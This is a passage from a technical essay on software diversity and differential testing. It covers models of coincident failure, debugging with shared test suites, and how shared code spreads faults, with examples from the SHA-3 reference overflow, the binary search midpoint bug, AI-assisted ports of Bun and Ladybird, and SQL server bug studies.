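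On inputs where θ is above one half, adding versions makes a majority vote more likely to be wrong but still makes a comparison more likely to detect the failure. Eckhardt and Lee considered inputs on which 60% of the population fails. A single version fails on such an input with probability 0.6, a majority of three with probability 0.65, and a majority of five with probability 0.68. But all five fail with probability only 0.08, and a comparison can miss the input only in that case. Adding versions stops helping a comparison only where θ = 1, meaning every program in the population gets the input wrong.

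### Two methods with different hard inputs

Eckhardt and Lee drew both versions from the same population. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller generalised the model by giving each version its own. If a manager makes one team use another programming language or another way of testing, some programs become more likely and others impossible, and an input can be hard under one method and easy under the other. Let θ_A and θ_B be the difficulty functions for methods A and B. Two versions, one from each method, both fail on a fixed input *x* with probability θ_A(*x*)θ_B(*x*). Averaging over inputs gives

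*P*(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance, Cov(θ_A, θ_B), is positive if inputs that are hard under one method tend to be hard under the other, and negative if they tend to be easy under the other. If A and B are the same method, the covariance is the variance of θ_A, and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's.

A negative covariance makes the pair better than independent. Take the same numbers as before, but give each method its own hard 1% of inputs:

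| Inputs | Share of use | θ_A | θ_B | Contribution to joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard under A | 1% | 0.09 | 0.0001 | 0.00000009 |
| Hard under B | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.09 | 0.00000009 |
| All others | 98% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |

Each version still fails on about 1 in 1,000 inputs, but both now fail together on only about 1.9 inputs in 10 million. This is about a fifth of the rate expected if they failed independently, and less than 1/400 of the rate for two versions developed with the same method.

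The gain depends on the two hard sets having almost no overlap. If a tenth of each set is hard under both methods, the joint failure rate rises to about 8 in a million, eight times the independent figure. To keep the joint rate no higher than that figure, the sets can share at most 1% of their members, which is the overlap expected by chance between two unrelated sets of this size.

Littlewood and Miller calculated the covariance for two sets of real programs. It was positive in Knight and Leveson's data and negative in an experiment in which researchers had planted faults in the programs, but Littlewood and colleagues call the second case rather contrived. They saw no way to justify claiming negative covariance for a real system. They expected any two methods to differ at least a little, though, and therefore thought Eckhardt and Lee's formula was too pessimistic.

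Some of that optimism has a simple proof. The square (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, so

E[θ_A θ_B] ≤ ½(E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²]).

A mixed pair, with one program written using method A and one using method B, fails together no more often than the average of a pair written with A and a pair written with B. It can still do worse than two versions from A if method B produces much less reliable programs. The guarantee also doesn't extend to majority votes among three versions. Littlewood and colleagues note that one can construct cases where the majority vote fails more often with three equally reliable methods than with one method used three times.

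### Attempts to measure difficulty

θ(*x*) is the share of programs for a task that fail on input *x*, so estimating it takes many programs for the same task. Knight and Leveson's 27 versions were too few. The Online Judge, a website run from the University of Valladolid, publishes programming problems, accepts solutions from anybody and checks them automatically. It had collected millions of programs by 2004.

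In *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function*, Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen tested 2,529 first attempts at a problem that asks for an object's displacement, given a velocity and a time. They ran each program on all 40,401 permitted input pairs, and about three quarters of the programs were always right. The difficulty function was fairly flat, with an average of 0.186. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.23, according to Bishop and Strigini's *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function* (2014). Two randomly chosen programs both failed on 3.61% of inputs, compared with 3.47% if failures were independent. Most of the variation in difficulty came from 189 programs that failed whenever the velocity was negative, because the website had two conflicting versions of the problem. Without those programs, the joint failure rate matched the rate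 expected under independence.

Bentley and colleagues suggested that difficulty may be flat wherever a single simple formula covers all inputs. That is plausible, but the near-independence may also come from programs that fail on almost every input, which make all inputs look equally hard. In their data, 318 of the 2,529 programs failed on at least 99% of the inputs, and 90 of these read only the first line of a file with many lines. Any tester would reject such programs after one run, so the near-independence is weak evidence about programs good enough to be worth comparing.

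In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, van der Meulen (2008) examined more than sixty problems from the same website, one of them in particular detail. In that problem, a chain starts from a whole number, and each step halves the current number if it is even or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, until the chain reaches 1. The program receives two numbers, *i* and *j*, and must report the length of the longest chain that starts anywhere between them. The problem does not specify that *i* is the smaller number, and some 3,585 programs, about a quarter of those analysed, returned 0 when it was larger. These failures make difficulty jump when *i* exceeds *j*. A few common mistakes of this sort largely determined the shape of the measured difficulty functions.

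To see how reliability affects the dependence between failures, van der Meulen removed the worst programs from the pool step by step and recalculated the joint failure rate each time. Pairs of unreliable programs failed almost independently, but failures became more correlated as the programs became more reliable. For reliable programs, adding a second version reduced the failure rate by a factor of about 100 on average, which means the second version failed on roughly 1% of the inputs on which the first failed. If two programs each failed once in 100,000 inputs and their failures were independent, the reduction would be a factor of 100,000.

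The Online Judge also offered a test of Littlewood and Miller's idea, because people had solved the same problems in different languages. Van der Meulen and Revilla (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, analysed 89,402 programs for 60 specifications and found that using two languages helped only slightly. The thesis, which covers C, C++ and Pascal, reports that Pascal programmers made almost no mistakes in loops that count from one number to another, while C and C++ programmers made many different ones. Otherwise the kinds of mistake did not differ significantly between the languages. This is not very surprising, since a programmer using any of them can forget that *i* may be larger than *j*.

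These programs are small, from tens to hundreds of lines, and students probably wrote most of them. Van der Meulen also used each author's first submission that was not completely wrong, so the programs had not gone through normal debugging. The measurements show that difficulty varies and that a few common mistakes can account for most of it, but they don't show how much difficulty varies in a compiler or a flight controller.

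### What the formulas leave out

Nobody is likely to have thousands of compilers from which to estimate θ. Bishop and Strigini knew of no credible way to estimate it for a particular safety system, so they asked what one could conclude from partial knowledge. If θ_max is the highest difficulty of any input, then θ(*x*)² ≤ θ_max θ(*x*) for every *x*, and averaging gives

*P*(both fail) ≤ θ_max × *P*(one fails).

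In the example with one hard input in a hundred, this limit is 9.0 joint failures in 100,000, not far above the true 8.1. The limit is useful because it holds for any distribution of inputs. But it assumes independent draws, as Eckhardt and Lee's formula does. If two teams copy the same routine, or a manager gives both the same wrong answer to a question, joint failures can exceed the limit.

The formulas also overcount the failures that differential testing would miss. They include all coincident failures, not just identical ones, because Eckhardt and Lee were concerned with systems for which both are dangerous. In the chain-length problem, some programs returned 0 when *i* was larger than *j*, and others returned 1. Both kinds fail on the same inputs, so θ treats them alike. Comparing a program that returns 0 with one that returns 1 exposes the mistake at once, but two programs that return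 0 give the same wrong answer on nearly half of all the inputs van der Meulen tried. If a quarter of programs return 0, then in about 6% of random pairs both programs will, and comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

The most serious omission concerns attackers. An attacker who knows only which inputs are hard can send just those. In the example, two random versions both fail on 0.81% of the hard inputs, a hundred times the rate for random inputs. Bishop and Strigini's limit still covers this case, but it doesn't cover an attacker who has read the two programs, because in the model the choice of input can't depend on which versions were drawn.

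Such an attacker needs just one input on which both versions fail, and θ alone does not determine how likely such an input is to exist. Suppose again that θ = 0.09 on every hard input. If 9% of programs fail on all the hard inputs and the rest fail on none of them, fewer than one pair in a hundred has a joint failure there. If instead each program fails on its own random 9% of the hard inputs, and there are thousands of hard inputs, practically every pair has some joint failures. Both populations have the same difficulty function, and in both a random pair fails together on an average of 8.1 random inputs in 100,000.

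## What remains after versions have been debugged against each other

The models of Eckhardt and Lee and of Littlewood and Miller describe programs at a single moment, but versions change during testing as testers find differences between them and repair the faulty one. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, extended both models to programs under repair. They found that two versions drawn from one population are more likely to fail together if both are debugged with the same tests than if each is debugged with its own, even if the testers recognise every failure.

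### Tests in common

Popov and Littlewood treat a test suite (a set of test inputs) as a random draw, as Eckhardt and Lee treated a program. They assume at first that a perfect judge recognises every failure and that each repair removes the fault completely without adding a new one. Let ξ(*x*, *t*) be the probability that a randomly drawn version still fails on input *x* after debugging with suite *t*. Let ζ(*x*) be the average of ξ(*x*, *t*) over all the suites that could be drawn. In effect, ζ is the difficulty function after debugging.

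If each version has its own separately drawn suite, both still fail on *x* with probability ζ(*x*)². If they share a randomly drawn suite *T*, the probability is

E[ξ(*x*, *T*)²] = ζ(*x*)² + Var(ξ(*x*, *T*)),

where the variance measures how much the result for *x* depends on which suite the testers happened to draw. In the earlier models, two separately written versions at least failed independently on any fixed input. With a common suite they no longer do.

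Suppose 30% of all versions contain the same fault, which makes them fail on the same small group of inputs, and a test suite has a 50% chance of including at least one of those inputs. If each version is debugged with its own suite, the fault remains in a given version with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and in both with probability 0.15² = 0.0225. If the two versions share a suite, the fault remains in both when both started with it (0.3² = 0.09) and the suite missed it (0.5), which gives a probability of 0.045. The variance term accounts for the extra 0.0225. When the fault remains in one version, the shared suite must have missed it, so that suite can't have removed it from the other version either.

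Knight and Leveson avoided this effect by giving each of their 27 programs a different set of 200 acceptance tests. Popov and Littlewood thought the common practice in industry was to use a single set for all versions.

If tests take much more effort to write than to run, a project may do better to run both suites on both versions than to run a separate suite on each. In the example, each version then keeps the fault with probability 0.075 instead of 0.15. Popov and Littlewood expected the pair to become more reliable too, unless the additional tests found nothing. That holds when the two versions' faults cover different inputs. In the example, though, the fault covers the same inputs in both versions, so it survives in both only if both suites miss it, whether each version gets one suite or both. The probability that both versions keep the fault therefore stays at 0.0225.

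If the teams used different development methods, a covariance replaces the variance. This covariance could in principle be negative, in which case a common suite would help the pair, but Popov and Littlewood did not know what would cause this.

### Debugging without a judge

Back-to-back testing runs both versions on the same inputs, without a perfect oracle that would detect every failure. Popov and Littlewood could not model it in general, because the result depends on how often coincident failures are identical, but they worked out the two extremes. If coincident failures are never identical, every failure shows up as a difference between outputs, and comparison does as well as a perfect oracle with a common test suite. If they are always identical, comparison detects a failure only when one version fails alone. Fixing those failures improves each version but does not change the probability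 that both fail.

In a pessimistic example, two versions accept the same million inputs, all equally likely. Each version fails on 100 inputs, and on 20 of these both fail with the same wrong output. Each therefore has 80 failures of its own, and comparing the versions on every input shows 160 differences. If programmers correct the faulty version wherever a difference appears, and no correction affects the shared failures, both versions still fail on the same 20 inputs.

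| Failures corrected in each version | Each version fails on | Both fail on | Differences left | Chance that one fails if the other does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 160 | 20% |
| 40 | 60 | 20 | 80 | 33% |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 100% |

Each version is now five times as reliable, which is a large gain for anyone using only one. A pair that shuts down on disagreement also gains, since it no longer stops on 160 inputs that one of its versions handled correctly. But it still gives a wrong output without warning on the same 20 inputs as before. Although the repairs were all correct, the second version can no longer detect any of the first's remaining failures.

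The number of different outputs the programs can give partly determines which extreme is closer to the truth. Bishop describes a follow-up to the Project on Diverse Software (PODS), in which teams in England, Norway and Finland had each written a program for a nuclear reactor protection system. The researchers built versions in which they could switch on individual faults, and measured how often pairs of faults caused failures together. Some pairs never caused failures together, because one program's fault could only turn a 0 into a 1 and the other's could only turn a 1 into a 0. Comparing outputs exposes every failure such a pair causes. But if both faults change a yes-or-no output in the same direction, every coincident failure is identical and the pessimistic case applies.

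### Faults that overlap only in part

Programmers repair faults, and one fault usually causes many failures, so debugging can also remove shared failures, which the worked example leaves untouched. If each version's 100 failures all come from a single fault, any of the 160 differences leads to one of the two faults, and a proper repair also stops that version from failing on the 20 inputs where both gave the same wrong answer. All 100 of the other version's failures then show up as differences.

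Brilliant and Knight began work on this question in the 1987 progress report to NASA and continued it with Ammann in *On the performance of software testing using multiple versions* (1990). In the 1987 report, they consider a fault A in one version and a fault B in the other. A makes its version fail with probability *p* on a random input. In a fraction *r* of those failures, B causes the same wrong output and hides A. They call *r* the overlap ratio. They assume that programmers correct each fault as soon as they observe it and introduce no new ones.

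A perfect judge would need 1/*p* tests on average to reveal A. With comparison, A can come to light in two ways. A test may hit an input on which A fails visibly, which has probability (1 − *r*)*p*. Or a test may first expose B, and once somebody has repaired B, every failure of A is visible. If B fails alone as often as A does, each is equally likely to appear first, and the average number of tests is

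1/(2(1 − *r*)*p*) + ½ × 1/*p* = (2 − *r*)/(2 − 2*r*) × 1/*p*.

The first term is the wait until either fault appears. The second is the further wait for A's fault in the half of cases where B's appeared first. If B never fails alone, A's fault can be found only when A fails alone, and the average wait rises to 1/((1 − *r*)*p*).

| Overlap ratio *r* | Slowdown if B fails alone as often as A | Slowdown if B never fails alone |
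|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 0.98 | 25.5 | 50 |
| 1 | never found | never found |

Brilliant and Knight concluded that comparison is almost as good as a perfect judge except for faults with an overlap ratio very close to one. Even a 50-fold slowdown may be practical on a fast computer. To have a 95% chance of finding a fault that causes one failure in a million inputs, a tester with a perfect judge needs about 3 million tests, and one who compares versions needs about 150 million in the worst case of 98% overlap.

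A high overlap ratio doesn't always mean a long delay, either. Of the two missile-launch programs that omitted the 180-degree case, the second failed on only 37 tests in a million, and the first failed on all of those too. If their wrong outputs matched, the second program's fault had an overlap ratio of one. But the first program also failed alone on 194 tests in a million, so comparison would expose its fault after about 5,200 tests on average. Once that fault was fixed, comparison would expose the second program's fault after about another 27,000. A perfect judge would have needed the same 27,000 tests to expose the second fault, so comparison takes only about a fifth longer.

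Under these assumptions, comparing two versions permanently misses a fault only if the other version has a fault that produces the same wrong outputs on the same inputs. Such pairs were very rare among the 27 programs, so the worked example is too pessimistic for that task. It is more realistic when both teams have misunderstood the same requirement, or when a programmer handles the reported input as a special case without fixing the rest of the fault.

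### When the differences stop

In the worked example, comparing the versions initially reveals 80% of each version's failures, but by the end it reveals none. Once differences stop appearing, the remaining failures are the ones the versions share, so a testing campaign's early success is a poor guide to what it would detect later.

In 1986 Saglietti and Ehrenberger overlooked this change when they estimated the reliability of programs tested by comparison. They assumed that two versions are less likely to fail identically than to disagree. Brilliant and Knight accepted this as reasonable at the start of testing, but pointed out that comparison undermines it, because after exhaustive comparison the versions no longer disagree but may still fail identically.

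The same difficulty affects reports that a project found no common errors. Engineers at Sperry compared the two versions of the SP-300, an automatic landing system, during validation, and a later analysis of the project's problem reports found no design or coding errors common to both. To the extent that those reports came from comparison, they could hardly have revealed any. However, Sperry's designers were worried about common faults and also used other methods, which makes their result more informative. On the Airbus A310's slat and flap system, the developers relied on comparison so heavily that they started integration testing without first testing the individual modules. They explained that the two versions "each provide for the other the most stringent test environments".

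Compiler testers have since looked for correlated failures. John Regehr, who finds compiler bugs by comparing compilers, reported in *Independence in N-Version Programming* that the search had found none so far. A reader asked in the comments whether the method might be missing bugs that every compiler shares. It would miss them, but when many compilers are compared, finding no correlated failures is still some evidence that programmers rarely make the same mistake independently. If they often did, the mistake would usually appear in only two or three compilers out of five, and a comparison would reveal it. This argument does not cover causes that affect every compiler at once, such as an error in the language standard.

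### Corrections that spread an error

Teams that never see each other's programs may still receive the same corrections, as Knight and Leveson's students did when a question exposed a flaw in the specification. Popov and Littlewood compare this to running a small common test suite on all the versions. The suite doesn't represent normal use, because it covers only the inputs that the correction concerns, but it reduces the differences between versions in the same way.

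Correct clarifications are well worth this loss. Bishop describes how later experiments made it a rule to send every revision of the specification to all teams and to check that each had acted on it. UCLA's six-language experiment still had two common faults related to the specification, one caused by illegible text and the other by a failure to respond to a change. After the organisers tightened the procedure, the next experiment, with the aircraft electronics company Rockwell, found no specification-related faults after acceptance testing.

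A wrong clarification does far more damage. Popov and Littlewood suggest modelling it as a common test that, instead of repairing the versions, makes them all fail on the affected inputs. The difficulty function becomes 1 on those inputs, and comparing the versions will not reveal the error, however many are compared.

Testers can also create a unanimous failure by letting the majority decide which version is wrong. If a third version that is correct on all million inputs is added to the two unrepaired versions of the worked example, the three disagree on 180 inputs. The majority is right on 160 of these, and on the other 20 the two faulty versions outvote the correct one. Because the majority is right in eight cases out of nine, an engineer who investigates a few reports will probably find it right each time and may stop investigating. If the programmers then change whichever version is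 in the minority, all three versions, including the one that had no faults, end up failing on the same 20 inputs.

Adding a version to a comparison cannot add an input to *M*, the set of failures that the comparison misses, but changing a version can. Popov and Littlewood's bounds exclude this case because they assume that repairs introduce no new faults. PODS shows that wrong majorities can occur in practice. Back-to-back testing in that project found seven faults, all due to omissions and ambiguities in the specification, and Bishop reports that two of them were present in two of the three versions.

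### Measuring what comparison misses

Finding out what comparison misses requires another way of detecting failures, which early projects rarely had. Brilliant and Knight noted that some had used no other kind of testing, so nobody could study the faults that comparison missed. Others had compared their versions only after all other validation was complete. In a German project on reactor protection, Gmeiner and Voges found 18 faults at that late stage, about 14% of the total. This is good evidence that comparison can find faults that other methods overlook, but it does not show how many faults were common to every version.

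In Bishop's figures for the German project, specification faults made up 12 of the 104 faults found but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing, which suggests that their share grows as testing proceeds. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reported that the two difficult faults shared by the NASA navigation programs also came from the specification.

In *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection*, Leveson, Cha and colleagues (1990) compared voting with self-checks, which do not depend on other versions. A self-check is code that tests, while the program runs, whether the program's results and intermediate values make sense. Leveson and colleagues had 24 programmers add self-checks to existing missile-launch programs. The checks revealed faults that voting among 28 versions on a million random inputs had not. Leveson and colleagues attributed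 this to the checks' access to the program's internal state, whereas voting compares only final results. However, programmers differed greatly in their ability to write good checks, and many checks reported errors that did not exist.

The explanation suggests that voting missed at least some of these faults because the faulty programs still gave the right output, not because they agreed on a wrong one. The missile-launch program combines many true-or-false conditions with OR, which gives "true" if any of them is true. As Bishop explains, a wrong value for one condition then affects the result only when all the others are false. On any other test, the voter receives the right output and can't detect the internal error.

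*An experiment in software fault elimination and fault tolerance* compared voting with testing, code reading, and static data-flow analysis, which traces how a program assigns and uses its variables without running it. Most of the faults were each found by only one of the techniques, and the study concluded that voting is no substitute for testing. It also found that voting among untested programs might not improve the chance of a correct result enough for systems that have to be reliable.

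## Implementations that share code, algorithms or reference material

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that each version is drawn separately. If two products contain the same code, that code is drawn only once, and every failure that begins in it is a joint failure. In the earlier example with one hard input in a hundred, two separately written programs each fail on about 100 inputs in 100,000, and fail together on about 8. If both include the same library, and a tenth of each program's failures come from it, the library alone makes them fail together on about 10. Their wrong outputs on those inputs will usually match, so comparing the outputs will usually miss these failures.

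Products with different names can share code in several ways. A *fork* is a copy of a project that another group develops separately. BoringSSL, for example, is Google's fork of the OpenSSL cryptography library. Many developers bundle an existing library instead of writing their own. Others adapt a *reference implementation*, which the designers of a standard publish to show how it works. A *port* is a version of a program translated into another programming language. Programmers can also type in the same algorithm from a textbook.

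| What the versions share | What a comparison can still reveal |
|---|---|
| An ancestor, through a fork | Faults that one side has added or repaired since the split |
| A bundled library | Faults in the surrounding code, or between different releases of the library |
| Adapted reference code | Mistakes made in adapting it |
| A textbook algorithm | Slips in writing it down, and differences between languages |
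| An original, through a port | Mistakes in translation |

### A fault in the SHA-3 reference code

A cryptographic hash function turns a message of any length into a short value, called its fingerprint here. Digital signature schemes usually sign the fingerprint instead of the message, so nobody should be able to find two messages with the same fingerprint. The US standards agency NIST chose the hash function Keccak in a public competition that ended in 2012, and standardised it as SHA-3 in 2015. Keccak's designers published code for it, and Python, PHP, PyPy (another implementation of Python) and add-on packages for Python and Ruby all incorporated that code.

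In *A Vulnerability in Implementations of SHA-3, SHAKE, EdDSA, and Other NIST-Approved Algorithms*, Mouha and Celi (2023) showed that the designers' code had contained a serious fault since January 2011. The fault is in the part that accepts a message in pieces. SHA-3 processes a message in blocks, 144 bytes long in the variant with the shortest output. If a piece doesn't fill a block, its bytes wait until more arrive. For each new piece, the code decides how many bytes to take next, roughly as follows:

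```
take = bytes left in this piece, cut down to a 32-bit number
if take + waiting > block size:
    take = block size - waiting
```

The slides *How the SHA-3 Buffer Overflow Was Found using KLEE* (Mouha, 2024) give short Python and PHP programs that trigger the fault. They hash one zero byte and then another 4,294,967,295. The code adds the one byte still waiting to the length of the second piece, which gives 4,294,967,296, or 2³². A 32-bit number can't hold that, so the sum wraps round to 0. The code reduces the amount to process only if the sum is greater than 144, so it mixes almost 4 GiB of input into memory starting at a 200-byte buffer. This is a *buffer overflow*, in which a program writes past the end of the space set aside for the data.

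The same overflow happens whenever *x* bytes are waiting and the next piece has between 2³² − *x* and 2³² − 1 bytes. With a longer piece, the code loops forever. The contents of the message don't matter. If a tester picks a random first piece shorter than a block and a random second piece of less than 4 GiB, then on average 72 bytes are waiting, and 72 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible second lengths cause the overflow. The tester would trigger it about once in 60 million attempts, many of which would require hashing gigabytes of data.

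An attacker can trigger the bug by choosing the input lengths. Mouha and Celi's programs crash Python and PHP, but a crash is the mildest result. The code mixes in the input with exclusive-or, so zeros change nothing. If the memory beyond the buffer is writable, 4 GiB of zeros have no effect except to wrap the count of waiting bytes round to 0. The program then hashes whatever follows as if it were the start of the message, so anyone can put those zeros in front of a message without changing its fingerprint. Mouha and Celi also constructed messages that produce fingerprints chosen in advance, and a file that runs an attacker's program when somebody hashes it.

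Comparing Python with PHP would add little on these inputs. If both crash, the crash alone shows that something is wrong. If both process the zeros without crashing, they return the same wrong hash, so the comparison finds no difference. OpenSSL has its own SHA-3 code without this fault, so comparing against it would expose the wrong hash, but only if the test happened to split the message at a point that triggers the fault.

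### Why the published tests missed it

Implementers of a hash function check their code against published *test vectors*, which are messages with their correct fingerprints. NIST's validation programme passed each message to the code as a single piece, and for years no message was longer than 65,535 bits, about 8 kilobytes. In 2020 Mouha and Celi announced that 11 of the 12 hash functions in Apple's CoreCrypto library looped forever on inputs of 4 GiB or more, and NIST added a test with very large inputs. That test still passed each message as a single piece, so it could not trigger the Keccak fault, which occurs only when bytes from an earlier piece are waiting to be processed.

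The competition had also required a test with a 1 GiB message. This was twice the length needed to trigger the fault in the final-round code, which measured pieces of the message in bits where the later code uses bytes. But a long piece triggers the fault only when a block is already partly filled, so the test missed it. All the implementations that relied on these vectors had the same gap in their testing, much like versions debugged with a common test suite in Popov and Littlewood's model.

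Mouha found the fault without a second implementation. He used KLEE, a *symbolic execution* tool, which runs a program with unknowns instead of actual inputs and works out whether any values could make a stated condition fail. His condition was that hashing a message in two pieces must leave the same number of bytes waiting as hashing it whole. He ignored the contents of the messages because only the byte counts mattered. After he added a check for endless loops, KLEE produced a failing input in about a second.

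For the corrected Keccak code, KLEE proved in 39 seconds that no input violates the condition. This supports the correction, but the proof covers only 128-byte blocks, a size that none of the standard SHA-3 functions uses. KLEE didn't finish in a reasonable time with block sizes that aren't powers of two.

Another finalist in the competition, BLAKE, had a related fault. In its 256-bit version, if a piece shorter than 64 bytes was followed by one of exactly 64 bytes, the code discarded the first piece. In 2015, seven years after submitting the function, the designers had to correct every implementation they had submitted. NIST had required a reference version and an optimised version from each team, but BLAKE's two versions would probably have agreed if compared on such a message.

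Mouha, Raunak and colleagues (2017) tested all 86 available reference implementations from the SHA-3 competition and found bugs in 41. Some of their tests checked whether the code correctly handled messages supplied in pieces. People trust reference code more than these results justify, and its bugs spread further than those in ordinary code because people copy it.

### A line from a textbook

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle item, discarding the half that can't contain the target, and repeating. The textbook way to find the middle is

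mid = (low + high) / 2,

where *low* and *high* are the positions at the ends of the part still to search. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that this line fails on very large arrays. Jon Bentley had proved a program containing it correct in his book *Programming Pearls*, and Bloch had used the same line in Java's standard library. The mistake seems to have travelled by teaching as much as by copying: Bloch had attended Bentley's lectures as a doctoral student.

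In an array of 1.5 billion items, numbered from 0, a binary search for a target in the upper half starts at the middle position, 749,999,999. The search then moves up, setting *low* to 750,000,000 and leaving *high* at 1,499,999,999. Their sum is 2,249,999,999, but a signed 32-bit integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647, so in Java the sum wraps round and the new middle position is about minus one billion. Java stops with an error, while a C program may read unrelated memory and carry on. Every search in the upper half of this array fails this way, but searches in the lower half work, as do all searches in arrays of fewer than about a billion items.

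The difficulty function θ is 1 on the failing inputs for all programs that use this line with 32-bit integers. Two such programs in Java would agree, because both would stop with the same error. But Python's integers grow as needed, so a Python version written from the same page would give the right answer, and comparing it with the Java version would expose the fault. The choice of language matters here, unlike in van der Meulen's chain-length problem, because the fault comes from how the language stores numbers. *A Survey of Binary Search* mentions a long argument over whether the algorithm or the integer type is to blame.

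Bloch's correction for C also contained an error. *Binary Searches and Mergesorts Still Broken?* (2006) quotes it as adding the two numbers and then converting the sum to an unsigned integer, which is large enough to hold it. C doesn't define the result when a signed addition overflows, so the conversion comes too late. The form given in the survey converts both numbers before adding them. A programmer who had copied the published correction into several programs would have given them all the same new fault.

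### Ports made with AI

Translating a large program by hand used to take so long that few projects tried it. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner supervised AI agents that translated Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that translating the 535,496 lines of Zig took 11 days. He also states that he and his colleagues work for Anthropic, whose model did much of the translation. The agents worked file by file, and two others checked each file's Rust against the Zig. The finished port passed Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million checks and didn't need translating because it was written in TypeScript.

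These checks can find translation mistakes, which suits the goal of keeping Bun's behaviour while changing its language. But if the original gives a wrong answer that no test covers, a faithful port gives the same answer, and comparing the two programs doesn't reveal the error. When the programs disagree, developers usually treat the original as correct. For example, the Zig code ignored a stray last byte in some text, but the Rust code crashed on it, so the team restored the old behaviour. That was sensible here, but the same rule would also restore a bug if the original had one.

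One of the 19 regressions that Sumner lists involved an error copied from the original code. The Zig code for storing long file names had an off-by-one error at the end of a list. The Rust port copied this error and also mistakenly kept a placeholder value that reduced the number of names the program could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Real projects reached the lower limit and triggered the old error. Rust's array bounds check then stopped the program, whereas the Zig builds for macOS and Linux had no such check and would have written past the end of the list.

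A port to another language can thus avoid some of the original's memory errors. Sumner reports that the Rust version of Bun fixes 128 bugs that still occur in the last Zig release, ranging from memory leaks to miscoloured help text, and Rust's automatic release of memory accounts for some of those fixes. Changing languages gives much less protection against mistakes about what the program should compute. Part of Bun began as a line-for-line port of esbuild, which is written in Go. A mistake in how esbuild interprets JavaScript could therefore have passed from Go to Zig to Rust, and the three programs would still appear to agree independently.

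*Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes how Kling directed AI agents to translate about 25,000 lines of Ladybird's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust in two weeks. The new code had to produce exactly the same bytecode, the instructions that the engine executes, as the old. Kling compared the two on more than 65,000 tests and ran both side by side while browsing the web. This is strong evidence that the translation is faithful, so anyone who later compares several JavaScript engines should count the C++ and Rust versions as one. If they were counted separately in a vote among five engines, a result they shared would need only one more engine to reach a majority.

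### How much separate products overlap

Products with separate code can have few failures in common. In *Fault Diversity among Off-The-Shelf SQL Database Servers*, Gashi, Popov and Strigini (2004) collected 181 bug reports for the database servers Interbase, PostgreSQL, Oracle and Microsoft SQL Server. Each report came with a script that triggered the failure. They translated the scripts into the other servers' dialects of SQL and ran them wherever they could.

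Only 105 scripts could run on more than one server, and 89 of those made at least one server fail. Twelve made two servers fail, and none made more than two. Two servers returned the same wrong result in only four cases.

| Pair of servers | Scripts that made at least one fail | Both failed | Same wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interbase and PostgreSQL | 43 | 1 | 1 |
| Interbase and Oracle | 29 | 0 | 0 |
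| Interbase and Microsoft | 35 | 3 | 2 |
| PostgreSQL and Oracle | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| PostgreSQL and Microsoft | 46 | 7 | 1 |
| Oracle and Microsoft | 14 | 0 | 0 |

For every pair, comparing the two servers would have exposed at least 94% of the failures. This would have been useful because database servers often fail without obvious signs. Of the 152 scripts that caused a failure on the server they were reported for, 80 did so without an error message, a crash or an unacceptable delay. Six of the seven joint failures of PostgreSQL and Microsoft's server, however, were obvious without comparison.

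The results are probably too favourable. A bug enters the sample only if a user noticed it in one product, and a wrong answer that every product gives is harder to notice. A user who suspects a result may well check it on another server and not report it if the answers agree. Counting bug reports also doesn't measure how often each fault causes failures in use, so four shared faults could matter more than their number suggests. The Oracle sample is also small, at 18 reports, because most of Oracle's reports omitted the script.

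The remaining 76 reports, 42% of the total, concerned features that only one of the servers could run. Comparing products tests only the features they share, so it could not have covered these problems.

In *Fault Tolerance via Diversity for Off-The-Shelf Products*, Gashi, Popov and Strigini (2007) added later releases of two of the servers and again found no failure common to more than two products. They also considered running two releases of the same product together, which would have tolerated a significant fraction of the reported faults. This pairing should catch less than two different products would, because successive releases share much of their code and some of their bugs. Comparing related code still has some use, particularly for finding faults that an upgrade has introduced.

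### Checking where the code came from

Before relying on a comparison, a tester can check whether the versions are independent. Many projects publish a *software bill of materials*, a list of the packages a product contains. The list shows bundled libraries if someone has declared them, but it may omit a file copied into a project's own source. When the Linux distribution Gentoo recorded the SHA-3 fault, it named Python and PHP but said it had not found out "what else might be affected".

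A product's name also doesn't establish which code runs. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-37454* (2022), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's entry for the fault, lists affected products by version. But in Red Hat's *CVE-2022-37454 XKCP* (2022), a maintainer explains that the company's build of Python was safe because Red Hat had removed the copied code and used only OpenSSL's. According to Mouha and Celi, Python 3.9 and later use OpenSSL's SHA-3 code by default when it is available. A tester who compares SHA-3 results from such a build with OpenSSL's is comparing OpenSSL with itself. A check for shared code therefore has to cover the installed build and the functions that the test calls.

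*Clone detection* tools search for similar program text or structure, and can find a copied file even if its variables have been renamed. They have more trouble with a port, which is written in another language, or with a single textbook line, which is too short to show whether a programmer copied it or wrote it out of habit. They can also wrongly suggest copying. Mouha noticed that Apple's and the Keccak team's corrected code for accepting pieces of a message became the same after a little tidying, although the two teams had written it independently.

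A project's commit history, the record of changes to its code, can show when a file arrived and from which release. The release can determine whether the project inherited a fault. In Keccak's submissions for the first two rounds of the competition, the number that later overflowed had 64 bits. The designers cut it to 32 only for the final round, so a project that copied the earlier code and never updated it would have escaped the fault. The history doesn't identify the source if a developer pasted in a file without saying where it came from, or rewrote it from memory.

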